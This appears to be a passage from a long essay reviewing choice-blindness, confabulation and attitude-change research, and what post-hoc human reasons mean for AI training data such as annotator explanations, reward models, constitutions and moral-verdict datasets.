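Telling people about the swaps may have made covert detection look more common than it was. Someone who noticed nothing at the time might look at the sheet, remember choosing a lake and talking about a mountain, and work out that the computer had swapped them. People may also say they noticed because they want to seem observant. In the experiment with faces, 11 of 20 people mentioned the swaps when the researchers asked only whether they had noticed anything special. After the researchers revealed the trick, all 22 who answered said they had noticed.

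That can't explain all the results, however. In the experiment with photographs, at least 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the wrong pictures before anyone had told them about the swaps. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a similar result from Singapore, where 32 people reported 17% of swapped faces immediately. Only 12 of them had reported a swap by the end of the task, but another 12 mentioned one when the researchers asked whether there had been any problems.

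Covert detection seems to have been much less common with faces. People picked out 29% of the swaps they had not reported, but they also picked out 9% of the pairs that the computer had not swapped, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses. Yet they failed to pick out almost half of the swaps they *had* reported, so the test must also have missed some that they noticed silently. If people remember a noticed swap equally well whether or not they report it, and pick out unnoticed swaps only as often as unswapped pairs, then they had noticed roughly half of the unreported face swaps and nearly all of the unreported photograph swaps. These estimates are rough, because saying something aloud probably makes it easier to remember. But they suggest that the paper's overall figure, that two thirds of unreported swaps were covert detections, combines two very different results.

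The pupil measurements are harder to interpret. In both experiments, people's pupils widened more when they saw a swapped picture than when they saw the one they had chosen, even if they didn't report the swap. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed and were surprised. But with faces, pupils also widened for swaps that people neither reported nor identified. Either people had noticed these swaps and then forgotten them, or pupils can react to a mismatch that people aren't aware of. The computer also never openly showed people the picture they had rejected, so their pupils may have been reacting to a picture they liked less rather than to the swap.

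An earlier study supports the opposite conclusion. In an experiment reported in *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (Pärnamets, 2015), 76 people detected 59% of face swaps on a computer. Their pupils were wider when they detected a swap than when they didn't, which Pärnamets takes as evidence that people who stay silent are not just trying to please the experimenter. Grassi and colleagues found no such difference, although they had few unreported swaps to compare. Because the pupil data conflict, the best evidence for covert detection is what people said before they knew about the swaps.

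Some people may sense that something is wrong without knowing what. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, reversed people's answers to political statements in Argentina. Participants were less confident in the reversed answers than in their real ones, even when they didn't detect the swap. The researchers call this "unconscious detection", but the lower confidence might equally come from people who had conscious doubts and didn't mention them.

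### What makes people report a swap

A participant who receives the wrong photograph has to decide who made the mistake. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested whether people report more swaps when they have reason to doubt the researchers. They asked 77 students to choose between faces, and halfway through the task some of the students saw a fake Windows error message. An actor posing as a researcher then either fixed the problem confidently or admitted he didn't have the skills to fix it.

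Of those who had met the incompetent researcher, 44% reported the next swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error message. By the last swap, the three groups no longer differed significantly. The researchers also ran two other experiments. In one, the actor pretended to be another participant and praised or criticized the laboratory in the waiting room. In the other, 442 people read different welcome messages online. In both, people with low expectations reported the first swap more often, but the difference soon disappeared.

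Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap makes people feel that something is wrong, and that they speak up only if the feeling is strong enough. If they think the researchers make mistakes, a weaker feeling is enough. This would explain why people with low expectations in the last two experiments also reported slightly more swaps that had not happened.

This could describe people who know about a swap and are too polite to mention it, or people who are unsure what they chose. Someone who only vaguely remembers a face and trusts the researcher can sensibly conclude that the memory is wrong. Even after meeting the incompetent researcher, most people did not report the next swap, although they only had to click a button saying "I chose the other card". Embarrassment is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

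Other experiments support this. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* reports that people still accept some outcomes they did not choose even when told to look for false ones, though they then have no reason to hide a swap they notice. How well they detect swaps depends on how likely they think a swap is and how easy the options are to tell apart.

*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports a similar result for eyewitnesses. Researchers warned some witnesses that errors might occur, then swapped the witnesses' identification decisions. The warning helped people notice swaps sooner but didn't increase the number they noticed. Across all groups, witnesses reported 19% of swaps immediately and 61% at some point. Much of the difference between these figures depends on later questions, as in many other studies.

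The method of swapping may matter too. *Depolarizing American voters* describes two experiments in which researchers reversed Americans' answers to political questions. Participants corrected only 12% of the swaps when the researchers used a paper survey and a magic trick, but 41% in a second experiment, done on a computer, where the swaps were less convincing. The paper suggests that because paper forms don't normally change, people who see one they have just filled in must believe either that the answers are theirs or that they made several large mistakes. Computers often go wrong, which gives people a third explanation. This is only a plausible guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

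It is also probably one reason why the 2005 participants reported so few swaps. The experimenter handed them a card that they had apparently just pointed to, whereas people at a computer could blame the software or a slip of the finger. If so, the card trick is a strong test of whether people can accept a substitute, but it doesn't reliably show how often they would accept one with weaker evidence against their memory.

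People are harder to fool about choices they are sure of. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, participants were more likely to report a swap if they had felt confident in the original choice. The paper also cites studies in which children spotted about 85% of swaps between familiar chocolate brands, and others in which adults detected almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. A person who has never cheated can check a false answer against memories of real events, but someone shown a reversed answer about surveillance may have only the rating they gave a few minutes earlier to compare it with.

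However, making a choice more relevant to people doesn't always help them notice a swap. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of swaps immediately and more than half in retrospect, whether or not the choice had much to do with them. In the experiment with photographs, a better chance of winning a prize for correct answers made no detectable difference, although the participants were already highly motivated.

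Poor memory may also contribute to choice blindness, since people notice fewer swaps when the pictures are hard to remember. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones. But *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that eyewitnesses who noticed a swap at once had been no more accurate in identifying the person than those who missed it. Petitmengin and her colleagues' guided interviews also helped people detect many more swaps, so people can often remember more about a choice than they use when an experimenter simply asks why they made it.

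### If many people noticed

Nobody knows how many participants in the moral survey noticed a reversal and kept quiet, because the researchers didn't ask everyone to pick out the reversed statements afterwards. If participants silently noticed half of the reversals they didn't report, as seems to have happened with faces on a computer, they still missed about a quarter of all the reversals. If they behaved like the people who saw photographs, they missed almost none.

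The survey was probably more like the experiment with faces. Most of the people who never mentioned a swapped photograph thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, which is easy to believe after the computer has shown several. The survey had only two reversals, on a form that participants had filled in themselves. It would also be strange to defend a view one rejects about immigration or war to a stranger when one could easily say "I must have misread that". A questionnaire experiment in *Self-delivered misinformation* suggests that many people do give such an explanation. Participants corrected 61% of 161 swapped answers, and those who corrected one without suspecting a trick said that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Still, 72% of participants accepted at least one of their three swapped answers.

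Others may really have come to prefer the option in front of them, as Bortolotti and the philosopher Ema Sullivan-Bissett have proposed. Someone who was undecided about surveillance might read the reversed statement, find it convincing and argue for it sincerely. The reasons she gives could then accurately describe what she thinks now, and her only mistake would be to believe that she had thought so all along. Researchers can test whether such a change lasts by asking people again later.

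Covert detection changes what the experiments show about self-knowledge. Confabulation is sincere, so someone who knows a photograph is the wrong one and explains it anyway isn't confabulating. In 2005, people reported 13% of the swaps, when they had good reason to trust the experimenter and little reason to care. That figure can't be used to calculate how many people didn't know what they had chosen, because some may have noticed a swap without mentioning it.

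Whether people were mistaken or just going along with the experimenter matters less to anyone who has to rely on their explanations. In both cases they gave a plausible reason for a choice they never made, and neither the raters nor the analysis of their words found much to distinguish it from a reason for a real choice. A company that asks annotators to explain why they preferred one of two AI responses would face the same problem, because even a detailed and confident explanation wouldn't show that the annotator had made that choice.

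## How explaining a position changes later attitudes

When people accept a false record of their own choice or opinion, their views often move towards it. In several experiments, researchers showed people such a record, asked them to explain the answer it contained, and later asked for their views again. Many people's views had moved closer to the false answer, and in one study some of the change lasted at least a week.

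### Faces that people thought they had chosen

A choice is partly a sign of what someone already preferred, so later ratings may agree with it even if choosing didn't change them. Psychologists have long believed that choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rate some paintings, choose between two they rated about equally, and rate them all again. The chosen painting tends to go up and the rejected one down. But Keith Chen and Jane Risen found the same pattern when people chose only after both ratings, so the choice couldn't have caused it.

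Swapping avoids this problem, because the experimenter decides which option people believe they chose. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) used their card trick on 40 people, who chose one face from each of 15 pairs. Participants explained six of their choices, and for three of these the experimenter had swapped the faces. They then chose from all the pairs again and finally rated each face on its own.

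When the experimenter had not swapped the faces, people chose the same face again 93% of the time. After a swap, they did so 57% of the time, or 44% if they hadn't noticed it. In the final ratings, they scored their original choice 1.2 points higher than the other face on a ten-point scale in the unswapped pairs, and 0.2 points higher in the swapped ones.

Participants might have warmed to the rejected face because they had spent longer looking at it. In a second experiment, the researchers showed some people the rejected face for ten seconds without pretending that they had chosen it. These people kept to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% after a swap, a difference that was only just statistically significant. People who looked at their chosen face for ten seconds kept to it 88% of the time, so looking may explain part of the change, though probably not all of it.

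Participants always had to explain the swapped choice, so these experiments can't show whether explaining it mattered or whether believing they had chosen the face was enough. All the measurements also came from a single session.

### Political attitudes a week later

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues addressed both questions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). They tested 140 people on a Swedish university campus, then repeated the experiment with another 232.

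1. Participants marked on a line how much they agreed with 12 political statements, such as that all elementary school students should get free homework help.
2. A tablet showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the line. Everyone read the statements aloud and said how much they agreed. Half of the participants also explained why. Anyone could press a button to change an answer.
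3. A few minutes later, they rated the same statements on paper, mixed with new ones.
4. About a week later, they rated them again.

Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. The table shows how often their later ratings were on the opposite side of the line from their original answers.

| | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
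|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered answers that people accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered answers that people corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Answers the tablet left alone | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

People who accept an altered answer probably have weaker opinions to begin with, and they had felt less confident in their original answers. The fairest estimate therefore includes every altered answer, even those people corrected, because the researchers chose which answers to alter at random. By this estimate, attitudes moved about 12 mm along a 100 mm line within minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 mm in the first experiment and 7 mm in the second. That is modest, but it came from a single brief conversation, after which people returned to their usual friends and news. Strandberg and colleagues note that an earlier study of faces had found no effect after a week.

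Giving reasons seemed to make the change larger. In the two experiments combined, people who had only acknowledged a false answer moved about 20 mm towards it within minutes and were still about 10 mm closer a week later. Those who had also explained it moved about 30 mm at first and were still about 20 mm closer after a week.

This comparison is less reliable than it looks because it leaves out the answers people corrected. In both experiments, people who had to give reasons corrected more of the altered answers, 53% against 44% in the first and 56% against 46% in the second. Perhaps some people with firmer views noticed the alteration only when they tried to defend the answer. Those who still accepted the false answer would then be the easiest to influence, and we would expect their attitudes to shift further even if explaining had no effect. When the researchers compared all the altered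 answers, explaining added only about 3 mm to the shift in each experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant.

In the second experiment, participants spent 93 seconds on average giving their reasons, and those who talked for longer about an answer they had accepted did not change their views more. Among people who eventually corrected the false answer, those who took longer ended up slightly closer to it. The researchers had the impression that these people often began arguing for it and then backtracked, but people with weaker opinions may also have taken longer to notice the mistake.

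Researchers can also remove the deception to separate the effect of believing an answer is one's own from the effect of explaining it. A research report published by Fundação Bial, a Portuguese foundation, compares choice blindness with a version in which people know the answers aren't their own. The researchers used both to change unhelpful beliefs and found no large difference between them. They propose that attitudes change partly because people believe the answer is theirs and partly because they explain it, regardless of whose it is. If so, explaining an answer can change people's minds even when they have no false belief about what they said earlier. This would fit older experiments in which people moved towards a view after arguing for it aloud.

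### From single issues to votes

Changing your mind about one issue, such as homework help, might not change how you vote. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) tested whether altered survey answers would also affect voting intentions. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 general election, participants said how they planned to vote and rated 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly changed an average of 6.8 answers to favour the other coalition. Another 47 people kept their real answers.

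Participants explained about four of the altered answers each and corrected 22% of them. They then helped the experimenter count how many of their answers favoured each side. The final score contradicted the original position of 92% of participants, all of whom accepted it. They then marked their voting intention again on a 100 mm line from certain left to certain right. It had moved an average of 16 mm towards the false score, compared with less than 2 mm in the group with unaltered answers.

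The paper concludes that 48% of participants were willing to consider switching coalitions, while polls suggested that only about 10% of voters could be swayed. But the 48% includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% switched sides, while 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided and 6% went the other way. The comparison with the polls is also misleading, because polls measure how people intend to vote, not what they would say after someone had tampered with their answers. The researchers explained the trick straight afterwards, so the study can't show whether the change would have lasted until election day.

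Rieznik and colleagues adapted the Swedish study for Argentina's 2015 presidential election. In their face-to-face experiment with 56 people, nobody who had named a candidate switched to the other one, whereas about five would have at the Swedish rate. Online, 5% of people changed their voting intention after false feedback and 3.9% without it, not a significant difference. But the online version was a weaker test, since it only told people that a complex algorithm had matched them with the other candidate. In both countries, people who didn't change their minds often mentioned something the survey had left out, such as loyalty to their own side or strong feelings against the other.

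*Depolarizing American voters* also found that people could defend a false score without changing their overall view. In 2016, 122 people in New York compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as trustworthiness. For 69 of them, the researchers moved one-sided ratings towards the middle, then told them that most of their answers were "open-minded" and asked why. Of these, 94% justified the score. Yet they saw as big a gap in competence between the candidates as people whose answers had not been changed. The paper reports the same pattern in an online experiment with 498 people, where Clinton and Trump supporters were equally likely to justify a false score.

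The researchers didn't ask about the 12 traits again, so they could have missed changes in people's opinions of those traits that didn't affect their overall judgment. Participants may also have been happy to explain why they were open-minded because being called open-minded is a compliment. The paper suggests people might have reacted differently if the researchers had called them "wishy-washy".

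Attitudes can change even on important subjects. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. Across three studies, many participants accepted and justified the reversals. Their religious attitudes then moved in the same direction by more than one standard deviation, a large effect. Religious people were no less likely than atheists to detect the reversals.

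### Did people have an attitude to begin with?

Perhaps these attitudes changed so easily because people hardly had them. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a non-attitude. A person with no view on who should run Sweden's schools might mark the line almost at random, then accept whatever the tablet displays. The lower confidence behind accepted answers fits this explanation.

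But pure non-attitudes should also vary when nobody interferes with them, and most answers in these experiments didn't. A week later, at least 83% of the unaltered answers were still on the same side of the line, and their average position had barely moved. Some people might have remembered their earlier marks, but that is harder after a week, with new statements mixed in.

The results make more sense if people partly construct their attitudes when asked, using whatever comes to mind. Much the same things often come to mind from week to week, so their answers are usually stable. But people can also draw on what they remember saying last time, and the experimenter has changed that. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people end up somewhere between their original view and the false record because they give weight to both. This is reasonable, since a form that someone has just filled in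 is normally excellent evidence of what they think.

This could also explain why votes were harder to shift than opinions on single issues. Someone deciding how to vote can draw on years of loyalty, past votes and feelings about the candidates, so a few altered answers should matter less. But it doesn't explain why Swedes were more willing than Argentines to reconsider.

The researchers also argue in Scientific American that false feedback gives people nothing to defend themselves against. If a man picks out red trousers and his partner says he should have chosen the blue ones, he will probably defend his choice. But people who believe an opinion is already their own are free to consider what is good about it.

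### Holding oneself to an explanation

Strijbos and de Bruin (2015) argue in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* that when people explain themselves, they both report an earlier state of mind and create an expectation about how they will act. Someone who says "I did it because I care about fairness" leads herself and others to expect her to act fairly in future, and she can make the statement true, or truer, by doing so. Philosophers usually think of confabulation as a failed report, which Strijbos and de Bruin say leaves out this expectation.

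On this view, people who explain their actions can be wrong about what caused them, and they can also fail to let the explanation guide them later. Neurological patients who confabulate often seem to fail in both ways, since many are indifferent to the problems with their accounts. An ordinary person who gives a mistaken reason but then sticks to it fails only in the first way.

If giving reasons changes an attitude more than simply acknowledging an answer does, Strijbos and de Bruin's view would explain why. A person who has argued aloud for free homework help has committed herself to more than a mark on a line. But the same view might lead us to expect that explaining a *real* answer would strengthen it, and in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments it made no difference to people's later ratings. Perhaps commitment makes people hold a position more firmly without making it more extreme,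 and those ratings couldn't measure firmness.

A better test would check whether people apply their reasons to new cases. Suppose someone defends the false answer on homework help by saying that schools should treat every child the same. If she holds herself to that reason, she should become more favourable to free school meals for all children as well as to homework help. Strandberg and colleagues asked about the same statements again, so their results show that people's positions moved, but not whether people were following the reasons they had given.

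### Learning from one's own habits

In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman asks why people would have evolved to invent reasons for what they have done and then believe them. He thinks doing so lets them learn from the parts of their mind that don't reason.

People often act from habit, instinct or social norms, without working out what would best achieve their goals. These influences can contain useful information, because experience, evolution or culture has shaped them. Suppose a cook always throws away rice that has been out overnight because her mother did. When a guest asks why, she says that old rice can make people ill. She is wrong about why she throws it away, since she was only copying her mother, but her belief about rice is true. She can now use it to decide what to do with leftover pasta, which the habit didn't cover.

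Cushman calls rationalization a useful fiction. It is a fiction because the person treats the act as if it had come from beliefs and desires, and it is useful if those beliefs and desires improve later decisions. He compares it with inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. People who rationalize similarly infer goals from their own behaviour, and then adopt them.

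Several of the more than twenty responses published with Cushman's paper accept that rationalization has a function but disagree about what it is. Altay and Mercier (2020) argue that people rationalize to protect their reputations. They say that rationalizations affect what people do later because others hold them to what they have said, and that there is no good evidence that people reason better as a result. Sarnecka and her co-authors think the main benefit is that people who stick to their stated reasons are more predictable, which makes others more willing to cooperate with them. They add that a rationalization can lead to better decisions by making a person's beliefs *less* accurate.

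If these critics are right, people need reasons that others will accept, and those reasons don't have to contain any information about what caused the act. That is a serious problem for Cushman, because acceptable reasons are not always true. Both sides could still be partly right, since the cook's belief about rice is true even if she came up with it only to avoid looking silly.

*Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) raises two objections. The first is that people need an accurate picture of the world to plan well, and rationalization puts errors into it. The second, more worrying, is that a person who believes her own false explanation has no reason to look for the real cause. A smoker who decides that he smokes because it helps him concentrate may plan his working day around cigarettes, when he actually smokes because he is addicted.

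How useful a rationalization is should therefore depend on what caused the behaviour. People may learn something by rationalizing a habit they have tested over many years. Freya can't learn anything useful from a choice caused by where a nightgown lay on a table. In choice blindness experiments, people explain an answer that the experimenter supplied, so they can't learn about their own habits or instincts from it. If Cushman is right, these experiments feed false information to a process that works well when people's records of their own behaviour are accurate. But the experiments can't show that the process usually works well. To show that, researchers would have to find that people plan better after rationalizing real habits than after being prevented from rationalizing them.

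### A late reason can still matter

A post-hoc reason can influence later judgments, even though it can't have caused the one it explains. Strandberg and colleagues' results make this plausible, since people who argued for an answer falsely presented as their own often still leaned towards it a week later. Nobody has yet shown how much of that influence comes from the reasons themselves.

The hiring director's explanation could improve or worsen her later decisions. She said that Tim was more confident and more experienced. If she comes to value confidence more because it seemed to favour Tim, she may keep choosing candidates like him and feel that she is applying a fair standard. But if she holds herself to what she said about experience, she will have to look more closely at the next CV like Arya's. Her explanation would then be a good guide to her next choice, even though it was wrong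 about why she hired Tim.

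## AI training on written principles, reasons and moral verdicts

Training a language model on someone's explanation works the same way whether or not the explanation gives that person's real reasons. A model trained on the hiring director's explanation, for example, could learn to favour experience, even though bias determined whom she hired.

Developers write principles themselves or collect them from the public, ask annotators to explain their ratings, gather moral judgments and reasons that people have posted online, and interview people about what they pay attention to when they choose. People can give post-hoc reasons in all these cases. How much that matters depends on whether developers train the model on the reason, the choice or both.

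### Longer answers and more accurate answers

Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of answers. The longer answer is more accurate in half of the pairs, and the shorter answer is more accurate in the other half. The annotators pick the longer answer 70% of the time, regardless of which is more accurate. After each choice, they sincerely write that they picked the more accurate answer.

| | Longer answer is more accurate (500 pairs) | Shorter answer is more accurate (500 pairs) |
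|---|---|---|
| Annotators pick the longer answer | 350 | 350 |
| Annotators pick the shorter answer | 150 | 150 |
| Picks that really are more accurate | 350 | 150 |

The annotators pick the more accurate answer 500 times out of 1,000, as often as they would by chance. Accuracy therefore has no effect on their choices, and their comments are confabulations.

Reward models usually assume that people prefer one answer to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where *d* is the first answer's score minus the second's. A 70% chance corresponds to a difference of about 0.85. A model fitted to these choices would therefore score the longer answer about 0.85 points higher than the shorter one and give no points for accuracy.

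The developers could instead have fact-checkers apply the standard that the annotators named. A model fitted to the fact-checkers' verdicts would learn to prefer the more accurate answer, and it would disagree with the annotators on half of the pairs. If the developers then showed the annotators the errors in the answers they had picked, most would presumably want to change their minds. The annotators' stated reason did not explain their choices, but it was a better guide to what they wanted than those choices were.

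This works only if someone checks accuracy independently. A model trained to predict which answer the annotators would *call* more accurate would again learn to favor longer answers, because the annotators called the longer answer more accurate 70% of the time.

The annotators' stated reason could also be a worse guide than their choice. They may have wanted the extra detail and written "accurate" because it sounded more respectable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so a preference for length isn't always a mistake. In that case, a chatbot trained only for accuracy might give short, correct answers that leave out what people needed. Developers could test this by telling annotators which answers contain errors and seeing whether they still pick the longer one.

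In real data, length and quality are often hard to separate. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of comparisons, so annotators would have made almost the same choices whether they went by length or quality. People picked the better output 66.9% of the time. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found a clearer mismatch in medicine, where the answers people preferred were systematically longer even when they were no better on safety. But the invented annotators are probably an extreme case. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the responses people chose were only slightly longer on average, and that length alone was a poor predictor of their choices.

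### Principles from developers and the public

People who write a constitution state values and sometimes give reasons for them. Developers then train the model on answers that a language model has revised or ranked using the constitution, or on documents that discuss it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors, so some of the wording may come from systems that learned from earlier human explanations. Anthropic treats this constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and says that all other training should be consistent with it. A bad reason in the constitution could therefore do more damage than one in a single annotator's comment.

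The reason a company gives for a rule may not be why it adopted the rule. For example, a company might forbid its chatbot to recommend drug doses because it fears lawsuits, but explain in its constitution that patients get better advice from a doctor. A model that has learned this explanation might recommend a dose to someone on a remote island with no doctor, which is what the company wanted to prevent. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the stated reason should have been the company's real one.

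People who draft a constitution usually have time to think, and colleagues can challenge their reasons. But a company often has a position to defend, and Haidt notes that this tends to make reasoning one-sided.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way of getting principles from the public. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a model to follow it. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), this model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. The result is encouraging for public participation, but it doesn't show whether the winning statements describe how participants judge actual cases.

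Polis voters don't have to give reasons, so there may be no post-hoc reasons for a model to learn, but it is also hard to tell what a vote means. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) complain in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the statements which won support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people could vote for the second statement and disagree about almost every case. If the principle doesn't settle a case, the model has to rely on whatever it learned elsewhere about what is right, which is hard to inspect.

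Voting on principles can also lose information that people's verdicts contain. Many participants in Cushman and colleagues' study judged harm by physical contact more harshly than harm without it, then denied that contact mattered. They would presumably vote against the contact principle, so a constitution based on the vote would leave it out, while a model trained on their verdicts would learn it. If the participants were right to reject the principle on reflection, the constitution would be the better guide.

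### Explanations attached to ratings

OpenAI uses a document similar to a constitution, the Model Spec, as a shared framework for training and evaluating its models. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review chatbot responses on subjects where people's values differ. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. OpenAI looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to what people wanted, and tried two ways of testing them:

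- A reasoning model proposed changes, then kept those that made the Spec agree better with participants' rankings.
- A researcher proposed changes after reading the data, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them.

The first method tests a rule against people's choices, and the second tests it against their stated reasons. With the invented annotators, the first would produce a rule favouring long answers and the second a rule favouring accurate ones. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they agreed with its final proposals. Asking them would have been a good way to find out which method reflected their views better.

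Participants in the same study also rated criteria for a good response (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). For each prompt, they scored six criteria, such as presenting both sides of an argument, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and they could also write and score their own. They did this after ranking the responses, so they could easily have chosen criteria that justified a ranking they had made for other reasons.

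The researchers used these criteria to score new responses, then tested whether the scores predicted people's preferences. For 140 of the prompts, they asked 982 people to rank three responses to each prompt they saw: the earlier favourite, a rewrite that followed some of the criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be clearer and more helpful. When someone preferred one response to another, the preferred response had the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores better predicted the crowd's average ranking, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order. Predictions were more reliable when the scores were further apart.

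People's criteria therefore help predict what they and others will choose. Hitzig and colleagues also say that the criteria capture why people prefer a response, but the experiment can't show that. If people simply like longer responses, the criterion "give examples" could predict their choices without influencing them, because responses that follow it are usually longer. Hitzig and colleagues note that a response might have to be far too long to meet every criterion for a prompt. Comparing responses of the same length would be a fairer test.

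The scores predicted the choices of people who had written criteria about as well as they predicted newcomers' choices. If people had special insight into their own reasons, their criteria might fit their own choices better than newcomers' choices. However, each score combined the opinions of about 17 people, so individual insight would mostly have averaged out, as it did when Nisbett and Bellows compared participants with observers. Predicting each person's new choices from their own criteria, then from a stranger's, would be more informative.

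### Moral verdicts posted online

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The strangers give a moral judgment and usually a reason for it. Developers can train a model on the judgments alone or on the reasons as well. If Haidt is right, the strangers came up with many of these reasons after they had made the judgment.

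Language models write one word at a time, and each word depends on the words before it. If the training examples put the verdict before the reason, the model will learn to write them in that order, and its reason can't affect the verdict it has already written. Developers can make the verdict depend partly on the reason by putting the reason first in the examples, even if the people who wrote them reached their verdicts before thinking of any reasons.

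Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, tried this with two small models and two collections of moral verdicts. One situation is about reminding a coworker who crashed into the writer's car to pay for the repair. The verdict is "You should", and the reason is a rule of thumb that people who crash into someone's car should pay for the repairs. The researchers trained the models on 10,000 examples, with or without the rule before the verdict, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the wording of the models' verdicts matched that of the human verdicts.

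When one of the models wrote a rule first, the match rose from 0.23 to 0.46 on one collection but fell from 0.07 to 0.06 on the other. Naming a broad moral category first, such as fairness, raised the match on both, to 0.46 and 0.31. Adding a rule to the category made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rules were a distraction because they were much longer than the verdicts.

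Liu and colleagues also found that models had trouble applying what they had learned to unfamiliar cases. The examples "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" are both classed as undermining authority but share almost no words. Liu and colleagues argue that a model will classify a new situation correctly only if it resembles one from training. However, their models were tiny by current standards, and matching the wording of a verdict is a crude measure of whether the verdict is right. The results are a reason not to assume that adding any stated reason will help, but they are not strong evidence about the best models of 2026.

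Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, used the Reddit forum to compare people's reasons with those of existing models. To make it less likely that the tested models had memorized the answers, they had an AI model retell each story in a style unlike a forum post, and kept only the 7.2% of stories that that model no longer recognized as coming from the forum. They then asked ten models to judge the remaining 1,618 dilemmas, for which they had 51,776 human judgments, and to give reasons.

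The models matched people well when nearly all the commenters agreed. When commenters were split almost evenly, OpenAI's models accepted the behaviour at rates that differed from people's by about 34 percentage points on average, because the models often gave the same verdict every time.

The researchers also sorted the reasons into 60 values. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models relied on them much more heavily.

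| Share of all the values mentioned | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Each group's ten most common values | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Some of this difference is expected, because a few models answering repeatedly should give less varied reasons than thousands of strangers. The percentages also combine reasons for both verdicts, so they partly reflect cases where people and models disagreed about who was wrong. Comparing reasons only where a person and a model reached the same verdict would show more clearly whether they justify it differently.

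Still, the models seem to have learned which reasons people commonly accept without learning how people's verdicts vary, perhaps partly because the same value can support opposite verdicts. In the paper's example, a man with two children doesn't want to pay for his brother's graduate school, although he can afford it. One commenter thinks he is right because he has a greater obligation to his children. Another thinks he is wrong because paying would set his children a good example. Knowing only that a commenter mentioned the children wouldn't be enough to predict the verdict.

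However, people's stated values carry some information about their verdicts. When Russo and colleagues prompted models with values that people often mention on a topic, the models' alignment with people improved by 64.3%. This improvement probably wasn't due only to the variety of the prompts, which could have made the models' answers more varied whatever the prompts contained. Varying the age and gender that a model was told to adopt produced worse matches than OpenAI's models achieved without such prompts.

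### Asking what people pay attention to

Klingefjord and colleagues think developers should ask people what they pay attention to when they make a choice, rather than asking for slogans or general principles. They define a value as a set of things that someone looks for in a certain kind of choice and considers part of living well. A woman choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend will check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second is a value, because being open matters to her only as a means to having dinner there.

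They tried the idea on 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three messages that someone might send to a chatbot: a Christian girl asking whether she should have an abortion, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters used.

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what should guide the reply. It could ask about similar choices the person had made, what good a rule was meant to protect, or what someone they admired would pay attention to.
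2. The chatbot summed up the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. For example, one person's card might describe looking for ways to help the girl make her own decision.
3. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser, which meant that the new value clarified what mattered about the old one or balanced it against something else.
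4. The researchers linked two values if most participants agreed that one was wiser for that kind of situation.

The result is a "moral graph", a network of 85 values and 100 links. The researchers found the best values for a situation using PageRank, an algorithm that gives more weight to links from highly ranked items. Developers could then have people or an AI model rate responses by how well they follow the top-ranked value, and fit a model to those ratings. The researchers didn't take this step, so the study can't show how such a model would behave.

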